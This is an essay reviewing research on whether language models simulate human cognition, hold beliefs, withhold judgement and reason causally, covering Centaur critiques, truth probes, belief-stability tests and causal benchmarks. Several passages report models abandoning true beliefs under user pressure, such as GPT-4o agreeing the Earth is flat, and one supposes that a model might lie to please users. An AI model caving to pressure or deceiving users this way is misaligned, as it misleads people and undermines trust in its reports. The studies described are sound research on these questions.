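Some participants keep pressing the same key, and others switch after every loss. A model can use these habits to predict choices without knowing what the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from doing this. In their experiments, Centaur outperformed the specialised models even without a description of the task. On some other tasks, it did worse than those models when they removed the participants' earlier choices.

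In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. In one task, a participant sees a tree with a certain number of leaves and branches, decides whether to plant it in a garden, and learns how many points the choice earned. Liu and Ding first deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and points. In another version, they replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J. In the most extreme version, they deleted everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

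Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the false instruction. Given only the sequence of keys, it beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The result with the bare sequence of keys is good evidence that Centaur can exploit habits. The other two results prove less. A reader who learned that a tree with four levels of leafiness would have earned 50 points could soon work out the task without instructions. In the test with the order to choose J, Centaur had to predict what a participant would do, not follow the order itself. If the transcript shows the participant repeatedly pressing other keys, a sensible reader concludes that this person is not following the order, so a model that predicted J every time would have misunderstood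 what was happening.

Centaur also did better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones, which a pure shortcut would not explain. Liu and Ding suggest this may be because the originals resemble the transcripts Centaur was trained on. To tell whether the missing content or the unfamiliar format was responsible, researchers would have to remove the content while keeping the format.

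### Four channels of information

Oh and Gobet (2026) did this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same transcripts as Centaur, and divided each transcript's contents into four channels. In one experiment, participants learn a hidden rule that sorts shapes into two categories, R and C. One participant sees a small white triangle and presses R, which is correct. A big white square comes next, and R is correct again. For a big black square, the participant presses C, but the correct answer is R. A big black triangle then appears, and the model has to predict which key the participant will press.

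| Channel | In this example | After masking the content |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Learn the rule that separates R from C | Only which keys are available |
| Stimuli | A small white triangle, a big white square and so on | "a shape" |
| Feedback | The correct category was R | A generic placeholder |
| Choice history | R, R, C | Unchanged |

Someone who reads the whole transcript can guess that the participant thought white meant R and black meant C, and has just learned that this was wrong. None of this can be guessed from the choices R, R, C alone. The masked transcript still has a statement about a shape before each choice and a statement about the result after it, so a model that only follows the layout should perform as well on it as on the full transcript.

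Oh and Gobet measured how much of a model's advantage over chance was left after each removal:

retention = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − original score)

k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the score for guessing. Suppose there are two keys, so ln k is about 0.69, and a model scores 0.39 with the full transcript and 0.44 without the instructions. Retention is then (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.69 − 0.39), or about 0.83. Average retention across eight models and 27 experiments was 0.84 without the instructions, −0.12 when the researchers also masked the content of the stimuli and feedback, and −0.26 when only the choice history and a list of the available keys remained.

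The critics were therefore right that instructions matter little. But they were wrong about the rest, at least for these models, because masking the content removed the whole advantage. Oh and Gobet report in their abstract that masking removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, though the figure is more exactly the masking step's share of the total fall from 1 to −0.26. Xie and Zhu's finding that choice history is enough held on the two tasks for which they had reported it, but not on most others.

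A retention below zero means that the models did worse than guessing. A model that had only lost useful information could give every key an equal probability and score zero. These models must have kept making confident but wrong predictions, probably because no transcript in their training data read "a shape" every time. Some of the fall may therefore come from the unfamiliar format rather than the lost information. Training a new model on masked transcripts would show how well a model can predict people from their habits alone.

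Another of Oh and Gobet's experiments avoids this difficulty because it shuffles earlier trials and removes nothing. In one task, people see three objects at a time and pick the odd one out. Each set is independent of the others, so shuffling the earlier sets should make no difference to the next prediction, and it made very little. In another task, people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Each offer depends on the previous answer, so shuffling destroys the logic of the sequence, and the models' predictions changed much more. The models were evidently sensitive to how each experiment worked, and not only to a general habit of repeating or alternating.

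None of these experiments used Centaur itself. But several of the small models predicted new participants in the familiar experiments about as well as Centaur did, so it would be surprising if Centaur ignored the content those models used.

### Unfamiliar experiments

Model size hardly mattered on experiments the models had trained on. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on these, although the largest had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. On 18 experiments that were not in the training data, the same models scored between 0.79 and 1.03, and larger ones did clearly better.

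The comparison with ordinary language models is more worrying. All 14 of the specially trained models beat the best ordinary one, Qwen3-14B, on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on unfamiliar ones. Qwen3-14B is as large as any of the 14, so it is a demanding standard for the smaller ones. Even so, the result means that much of what the models gained from Psych-101 was tied to the kinds of experiment in it. A model that had learned how people choose in general should have carried more of that gain over to unfamiliar experiments.

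Centaur, which is five times larger than the largest of these models, seems to do better. In a later study with a larger collection of experiments, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that Centaur's training improved its predictions on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This fits Oh and Gobet's finding that larger models transfer better. But Centaur had no such advantage over Llama on the reworded moral scenarios, where the usual wording pointed to the wrong answer.

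### Predicting a choice and making one

A model might use all the content a participant saw but use it differently. Suppose a friend is afraid of flying. We can predict that she will take the train, using the same facts she considers, such as the distance and the price. Her choice comes from her fear, but we can predict it by reasoning about that fear without feeling it.

In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) describe Centaur as reading the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and continuing it. They imagine a demon that can infallibly compare what an agent does in any two experiments. The demon would find that, for people, remembering a list of digits and choosing between gambles are different tasks. For Centaur, it would find the same task in all 12,720 possible pairs of experiments,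 because Centaur always takes in tokens and produces the next one.

They are right that Centaur predicts participants instead of being one. Whether it has only one task depends on how closely the demon looks. We could also say that people do the same thing in every experiment, which is to look at a screen and press a key. The differences appear only when we ask how they decide which key to press. Centaur, too, may compute its probabilities differently for digits and gambles. Oh and Gobet's smaller models treated the order of trials differently in different experiments, which suggests that their internal processing changes with the task.

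Orr, Cranford and colleagues made a stronger objection in an earlier paper, *Not Even Wrong* (2025). A theory of the mind has to rule some things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to remember an event more easily as time passes. Centaur's training method would learn such patterns as readily as real ones if they were in the data. Centaur's poor predictions of the artificial player don't answer this objection, because they show only what the model learned from people, not what it could have learned from something else. So Centaur's success shows that human choices are regular enough to predict, but doesn't explain why those regularities exist.

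In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of how the spaceship task was structured, without training them on the task. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers call it the "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's output by the process that produces the same output in people. If models with such different training can fit the same choices, a good fit is weak evidence that any one of them chooses as people do.

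Oh and Gobet accept this conclusion, although they defended these models against the shortcut charge. They see the models as instruments for estimating how predictable people are, which shows psychologists how much their theories still leave out. Binz and colleagues show how this can lead to an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model proposed that people count the favourable ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers then combined the two parts of the rule into a weighted average, and the new rule predicted people about as well as Centaur. Centaur helped the researchers find the new rule, but the explanation is the rule itself,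 which anyone can read and test.

This leaves open whether Centaur weighs the experts in the same way. Its predictions can't settle that, because the rule and the network predict almost the same choices. Researchers would have to check whether the network computes something like the weighted average, and whether changing those weights inside the network changes its predictions accordingly.

### How post-training changes the match

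Most people use assistants that have gone through post-training, rather than a model like Centaur. Binz and colleagues measured how post-training affects a model's match with people, using Psych-201, a new collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They compared Qwen, Llama and Olmo models before and after post-training, and scored them in the same way as Centaur.

Post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason and 0.07 for those trained to process images. These losses are small but growing. For the instruction-following versions of Qwen, the loss rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The versions without post-training kept improving over the same period.

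After post-training, a model's most probable response matched people's choices less often. Post-training may also make models more certain, which lowers their scores when people vary, but that alone wouldn't have reduced these matches. The losses were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned people's characteristic errors from text and then lost some of them when developers rewarded correct answers. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality, education and other details didn't help it predict that person's choices, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

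This is a defect in a substitute for human participants, but it is less clear that it counts against shared judgement. A student who learns statistics stops making some of the mistakes her friends make, and we don't conclude that she understands probability less than they do. An assistant's choices could likewise move away from people's because it follows standards that people endorse when they have time to think. That would not justify GPT-4o mini's verdict on the marathon runner, since no standard that people endorse makes it wrong to run a race.

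## Whether models hold beliefs

GPT-4o mini rated someone who ran on the marathon course about as harshly as someone who took a shortcut. It may have believed that the first runner cheated, or it may have had no belief about the runner and reacted to words that often go with cheating. Choosing between these descriptions requires some idea of what a belief in a neural network would be. The usual proposal defines a belief by its function, as any internal state that roughly keeps track of how things are and guides behaviour accordingly. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a model with such a state would have a real mental state, although a leaner one than ours.

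Interpretationists infer beliefs from behaviour, which is harder with models than with people. If someone prefers a bet that pays a dollar if it rains to one that pays a dollar if it snows, we can infer that she thinks rain is more likely. A model can't spend the dollar and may not care about money. We can't simply rely on its statements either. As *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out, people sometimes call a model's confident falsehoods lies and sometimes hallucinations, and only "lies" implies that the model believed something else. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for beliefs inside the network.

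### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state is right about most of what the model should have learned. It should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. We credit models with beliefs partly to explain their success, and beliefs that were mostly false wouldn't explain it. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, which excludes claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct".

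A model's state is coherent if it treats related sentences consistently. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false, it isn't tracking where the cup is. The consistency should extend to combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, so a model's only need to be coherent enough.

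Uniformity means that a network marks truth in the same way across subjects. If it marked truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another, researchers who could read its beliefs about cities still could not read its beliefs about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for the researchers' convenience. A network without uniformity would still track the truth in some sense, so a lack of uniformity is weak evidence that a model has no beliefs.

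Use means that an internal state influences what the model does in the way a belief should. Suppose a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the model's internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state.

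### Training a probe for truth

To look for such a state, researchers usually train a probe. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model and record the activity at the last token in one of the layers. In Llama-3-8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe has to tell from the list alone whether the statement was true. A simple probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

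where h is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w · h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Suppose there were only two numbers, h = (2, −1), with weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The exponent would use 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives p = 0.82. The weights define a direction in the network's internal space, and the further the activity lies along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true.

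In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy with slightly more complicated probes. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested these probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A probe that had learned only whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would fail in this way, because adding "not" doesn't change whether they do.

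In any set of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that are easy to verify online, so a probe could be detecting either of these properties instead of truth. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels by looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. But when most Westerners believe a statement, they tend not to believe its negation, so this method could also be detecting what most Westerners believe. Levinstein and Herrmann found it fragile too.

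Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used carefully built sets of simple statements to study how models separate true from false. In some cases, the direction in a model's activity that separated them differed even between closely related sets, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Later probes did better, and according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues classified statements as true or false with 94% accuracy from the activity in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

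### Information that a model may not use

Results like these show only that the activity in a model's early to middle layers contains enough information for a probe to classify a statement as true or false. *Understanding Large Language Models* goes further and takes them to show that the model itself determines in those layers whether the statement is true.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate the difference with a network that researchers trained on lists of Othello moves. Probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty from the network's activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe could have computed the board itself, even if the activity recorded only the moves. The researchers therefore changed the activity to correspond to a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed as expected.

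A probe can accurately read a concept from a language model even though much of what it picks up makes no difference to the model's answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a network contributed to a probe's reading of a concept and which contributed to the model's output. Removing the parts that contributed only to the probe made its reading collapse, but this never changed the output in three of four comparisons and changed it 25% of the time in the fourth. Removing the parts that contributed only to the output changed it every time but hardly affected the probe. Removing the parts that contributed to both changed the output in 17 to 78% of cases.

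Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and their coherence was moderate. Shifting their activity along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence that they use that direction. The direction was also consistent across subject areas when the probe's training statements were varied. The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have beliefs.

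Evidence of use matters most, but its strength depends on which behaviour changes. A model that switches from answering "true" to "false" may only have a state that controls those two words. A switch from recommending the umbrella to recommending the newspaper would show that the state also guides decisions in which nobody mentions truth. Yang and Jia's experiment on retractions comes closer to showing this, because nobody had asked the models whether their answers were true.

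### Typing errors, Yoda and French

Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France doesn't stop believing it when she sees the sentence with a typing error. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for the same stability in ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They altered true and false statements from four collections by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or putting them in the word order used by Yoda from Star Wars ("Much to learn, you still have").

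They measured how unusual the results were by their perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) · Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

Haller and colleagues also trained new probes on each kind of altered statement. A probe trained on ordinary English might fail on misspelt sentences because its training was too narrow. If a probe trained on misspelt sentences also fails, the more likely explanation is that the network itself no longer separates true from false clearly.

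On the simplest statements in their original form, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time. This figure fell as the statements became more unusual, as it did on the other three collections. The decline was about as steep for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Translating the statements lowered the figure more than the small change in perplexity would suggest. Negating them did not lower it, so the earlier failures on negated sentences probably came from the probes, not the models.

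Haller and colleagues conclude that what these models know is shallow and tied to familiar wording. That is a fair reading of the probe results, but it may not describe everything the models know. No people took the test for comparison, and a typing error in a name can leave a person unsure what the sentence is about. The probe results and the models' answers also changed differently with model size. In the probes, Llama 3.1 70B showed the steepest decline, with a slope of −1.53 compared with −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. But when the researchers asked the Llama models directly whether each statement was true, the larger ones were slightly less affected by the changes to the statements, so the probes evidently missed something that affected the answers.

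Other research suggests that translation need not have this effect. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, in which the same internal features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and only the last step used separate machinery for each language.

### Beliefs about text or about the world

A state could meet all four standards and still not be about what we think it is about. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, any beliefs the models have must be about which tokens tend to occur together. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet we have beliefs about other things, such as the weather.

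*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) offers some evidence on whether models hold beliefs. The researchers gave ordinary language models long sequences from 40 processes with hidden states, then trained probes on the models' activity to recover the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities can carry information beyond the probabilities for the next symbol. For example, if a machine prints 0, 0, 1 over and over, the next symbol is certain to be 0 before each of the two zeros, so a network that tracked only the next symbol would have no reason to distinguish these two positions. Most of the 40 processes were harder to follow than this one. When the hidden-state probabilities carried extra information, the probes found it in the models' activity, and they found more of it where theory predicted more.

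The hidden states show that a model trained to predict tokens can represent more than the next token, but they belonged to a system that outputs symbols, so this isn't evidence enough that a model has beliefs about Paris or penguins.

### Beliefs and actions

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they think having beliefs takes more than representation. Someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella. To have beliefs, a model would likewise need fairly stable tendencies to act on what it represents, in pursuit of something like a goal.

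The best evidence that models hold beliefs comes from coding agents. An agent breaks a task into parts, edits several files, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. We naturally say that the agent thinks the error is in a particular file and wants the tests to pass, and this description helps us predict what it will do next.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss several objections. One is that an agent's goals come from its user's instructions, and another is that it usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Neither is a very strong objection to the agent having beliefs. An employee still has beliefs about the tasks her manager sets, and a person with amnesia still has beliefs too. The agent also keeps whatever it learned in training. A more serious objection is that its apparent goals may be a patchwork of conflicting goals from training, the developer's instructions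 and the user's request.

They consider instability potentially the most serious problem. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs to the model. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a model might have one constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to achieve it. If the second suggestion is right, unstable answers are a sign of lying rather than of missing beliefs. But almost any pattern of answers would fit that explanation, so it needs evidence from the network's internal workings.

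Goldstein and Levinstein give an example from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously been the player deciding whether to accept. They see this as a sign that the model could reason about other players, but earlier text in the conversation could equally have influenced later text without such reasoning. They conclude that the evidence on whether models have beliefs and desires is suggestive but not decisive.

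### One number behind sixteen answers

Researchers can measure instability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something could predict its answers to 16 differently worded questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher average result. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model.

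Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. Suppose a bet wins r points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise. Someone who thinks the player is the werewolf with probability p should accept if p · r > 1 − p, or equivalently if p > 1 / (r + 1). For r = 2, this threshold is one third. The same threshold applies if missing a werewolf is twice as bad as accusing an innocent player, or if the instructions say to act above 33%.

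To predict decisions of this kind, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

log [q / (1 − q)] = α + β · (log [z / (1 − z)] − log [t / (1 − t)])

where q is the probability that the model acts, z is its inferred degree of belief, t is the threshold, and α and β are constants estimated from the data. Suppose z is 40%, t is one third and α is zero. If β is 10, the model acts 95% of the time, almost as if it followed a strict rule. If β is 1, it acts only 57% of the time.

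For the most capable models, the inferred belief predicted answers well. Given two cases, the prediction put them in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. Predictions for these models also stayed accurate when the formula was applied to a wording or an area not used to fit it. Weaker models were much less predictable. Some also needed a higher probability before acting when the question described the action as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

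Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. This gives some support to the idea that each conversation has its own beliefs, although conversations with the same model usually had similar ones.

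These results remove much of the worry about instability, at least for short decisions with two possible outcomes. They don't show that a model has beliefs in a richer sense, because a simple medical calculator that estimates a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold would pass the same tests. But the models could also play the game Werewolf, which the calculator can't, so "belief" is a more useful description of them than of the calculator.

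The strongest models may be more coherent than people, who are often swayed by whether a choice is presented as a bet or a loss. Smolin and Wilder warn against assuming that models form or revise beliefs as people do. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (2026) found that larger models were not automatically more consistent, and that further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical errors.

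### Beliefs under pressure

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a model at a single moment, but we also expect some beliefs to last. Sokol and colleagues distinguish how certain a belief is from how central it is, meaning how much else would have to change if it were false. We may be equally sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but far more of our other beliefs depend on the arithmetic. We should keep central beliefs even when we can't answer an argument against them. For example, most people can't say what is wrong with Zeno's proof that motion is impossible, but they still believe that things move.

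Sokol and colleagues challenged a model up to 20 times in one conversation, ran each conversation five times, and counted a belief as lost if the model abandoned it in any run. By that standard, the models eventually lost all five of the beliefs tested. Models from 2025 usually abandoned a belief within three to eight turns. Some models from February 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship and gave in only to longer arguments. One such argument was that a model can't check its own reasoning without relying on that reasoning, so it has no grounds for rejecting any particular claim.

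Sokol and colleagues note that no model, at the point of giving way, kept its belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. That is almost true by definition, since a model that kept its belief hadn't given way. But some models seem to have done this for a while, because one of the challenges Sokol and colleagues list is that the model admits it doesn't *know* something while preserving "every practical implication of knowledge".

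It is unclear how many of the models' final statements expressed a changed belief. One challenge was an instruction to drop all caveats and state plainly that the true claim was false, so a model that complied may only have been following the instruction. Sokol and colleagues discouraged pretence and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out unspoken pretence. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described a sun circling overhead like a lamp, which could reflect either a new belief or a made-up story. A better test would be to then ask the model for the time in Tokyo or the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If its answers still assumed a round Earth, it would still be using the old belief.

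Sokol and colleagues predict that people in the same conversations would more often concede the argument but keep the belief. This seems likely but remains untested.

### What the user believes

Keeping track of someone else's beliefs is a different ability from holding beliefs. Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* describes a study in which James Zou, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models, including GPT-4o, on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In Zou's example, a user says he believes that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The correct answer to his question is 10%, but ChatGPT explains that this is a myth and asks for more context. Models designed for reasoning also had difficulty telling beliefs from facts.

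KaBLE tests whether models understand other people's beliefs, not whether they have beliefs of their own. A historian with firm opinions may still misreport what medieval doctors thought, and a database can list everyone's opinions correctly without having any. In the example about the brain, the facts interfere with reporting what someone else believes, as they do for children who say that Sam expects popcorn in the bag labelled "chocolate".

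Some of these mistakes may come from training models to correct misinformation. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and found that they were more likely to accept a belief when it was expressed in certain ways. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less likely to agree with the user. That helps when a user is wrong about the brain and wants to know the truth, but not when he asks the model what he himself believes.

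Models may represent a user's belief without using it to answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models represent beliefs as distinct from reality, and that these representations can influence their answers. The representations influence planning and action less reliably, and often only when a prompt draws attention to the belief.

### Withholding judgement

Quattrociocchi and colleagues list as one fault line that a person can suspend judgement while a model always produces an output. This is true but proves little, because "I don't know" is also an output. The more important question is whether models give that answer when they should.

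Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with difficult factual questions. It takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often the model guessed:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For every 400 questions a model failed to answer correctly, Argon's rate would mean 16 wrong answers and Astra's would mean 236.

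All of these models write one token at a time, so that can't explain why Astra guesses. Its rate of guessing may reflect what its developers rewarded. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is more than c / (1 + c). If c is 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If c is zero, it should always guess. Students do the same in exams without negative marking, which doesn't show that they are unable to suspend judgement.

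A low guessing rate can also mislead. Suppose a model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all, but it refuses 96% of them at random. It would give about 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Its guessing rate would be only 1.6%, even though its refusals had nothing to do with which questions it could answer. A model that withholds judgement sensibly has to refuse mainly the questions it would get wrong, so the guessing rate means little without the number of right answers.

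Refusing sensibly requires some internal sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found such a sign in models as old as GPT-3.5. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) went further, training probes for six states to do with a model's own thinking and then shifting the model's activity along the directions they found. This changed the model's behaviour as predicted. Probes trained on mathematics and knowledge questions also worked on a new set of factual questions, so they were not just detecting features of one kind of task.

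In capable models, stated confidence also correlates with behaviour. Smolin and Wilder found that the probability a model stated when asked directly had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief they inferred from all its other answers. This counts against the claim that a model's "I'm not sure" reflects nothing inside it.

A model's stated doubts can match its decisions and still be a poor guide to when it is wrong, because the model may not be well calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain every day for a month and always packs an umbrella is consistent, but overconfident if it rains on only half the days.

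## Whether models build causal models

A forecaster could give well-calibrated chances of rain by counting umbrellas, without knowing what causes rain. Her method would fail only if someone asked whether banning umbrellas would keep the city dry. She could answer that question with a causal model, which represents what depends on what. Quattrociocchi and colleagues list causality among their fault lines because they think language models, like the forecaster counting umbrellas, combine pieces of text without any way to work out what a change would do.

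### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose the smoke alarm in a flat goes off when toast burns or when steam escapes from the bathroom. Each happens on 10% of mornings, independently of the other, and each sets off the alarm 80% of the time. The alarm also goes off on 2% of mornings for no obvious reason. Psychologists often combine such causes with a formula called noisy-OR:

P(alarm) = 1 − (1 − b) · (1 − m₁)^C₁ · (1 − m₂)^C₂

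Here b is the background rate (0.02), m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes (0.8 each), and C₁ and C₂ are 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The chance of an alarm is 2% with neither cause, 80% with one and 96% with both. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that toast burned:

| What we know | Chance that toast burned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Steam escaped | 10% |
| The alarm rang | 48% |
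| The alarm rang and no steam escaped | 82% |
| The alarm rang and steam escaped | 12% |
| The alarm rang because someone pressed the test button | 10% |

Once we know about the steam, we no longer need burnt toast to explain the alarm, so the probability we give to burnt toast falls from 48% to 12%. Psychologists call this explaining away. A judge who only noticed that toast, steam and alarms tend to occur together could easily raise the probability instead.

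The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, which *CRAwDAD* (2025) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing, or association, covers what we can infer from one observation about another, as in all but the last row of the table. Doing, or intervention, covers what happens when someone changes something. Hearing the alarm is evidence that toast has burnt, but setting it off with the test button doesn't make burnt toast any more likely.

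Imagining, or counterfactual reasoning, is about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose steam escaped this morning and the alarm stayed silent. Would it have rung if the toast had burned too? On a typical morning with both causes, the alarm has a 96% chance of ringing. But because it stayed silent today, we know that neither the steam nor anything else triggered it, so the chance is only 80%, from the toast alone.

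### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) starts from a theorem that observations can't determine the effects of interventions without added assumptions about the causes. By that reasoning, a network trained only on text should never get beyond association, yet models often answer causal questions correctly.

Zečević and colleagues argue that models can answer causal questions because the text they learn from already contains the conclusions. A person could use measurements taken in cities and on mountains to work out that altitude lowers temperature, but a model can pick this up from Wikipedia. It learns which causal statements usually answer which questions, and it learns false statements as readily as true ones. Zečević and colleagues call such a model a causal parrot because it recites causal knowledge that people worked out.

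"Causal Parrots" conjectures that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are repeating causal facts found in their training text. The paper admits that most of what it would need to prove this can hardly be checked. Learning from text also doesn't separate models from people, because most of us learned from a book or a teacher that temperature falls with altitude. The more relevant test is whether a model can combine causal facts in ways that nobody has written down.

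In their own tests, they asked models 20 questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got nine right, Luminous ten and OPT four, although always answering "yes" would have scored 15. GPT-4 got all 20, but an earlier version of the study was online by the time OpenAI trained it, so it may have seen the questions. Six other questions used invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of these right and GPT-4 got all of them. GPT-4 could not have read what a Quab causes, so it must have applied a general rule about chains of causes. This is more than recitation, though such a rule is a small part of causal reasoning.

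### Unfamiliar structures, then and now

Other researchers built larger tests whose answers can't be looked up. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, which tests whether models can tell when a set of correlations justifies a causal conclusion. For instance, suppose burnt toast and steam are each correlated with a smoke alarm going off, but not with each other. If no other variable is involved, the alarm must be their effect, because they would be correlated if it caused them both.

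GPT-4's F1 score on Corr2Cause was 29, compared with 20 for random answers. Models trained specially for the test did far better until researchers changed the wording of the questions. Paraphrasing lowered one model's score from 95 to 55, and renaming the variables lowered the score of a version of GPT-3 from 86 to 47. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66, and 84 when the researchers split the problem into four prompts. But their prompts also described a standard algorithm for such problems, so part of the gain may come from following that algorithm.

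CLadder, also from 2023, contains yes-or-no questions on all three of Pearl's levels and supplies the probabilities needed to answer them. GPT-4 originally scored 62%, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues used CLadder's software to generate nearly 10,000 new questions. GPT-5.5 got 95% right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 94% when they wrote out their reasoning.

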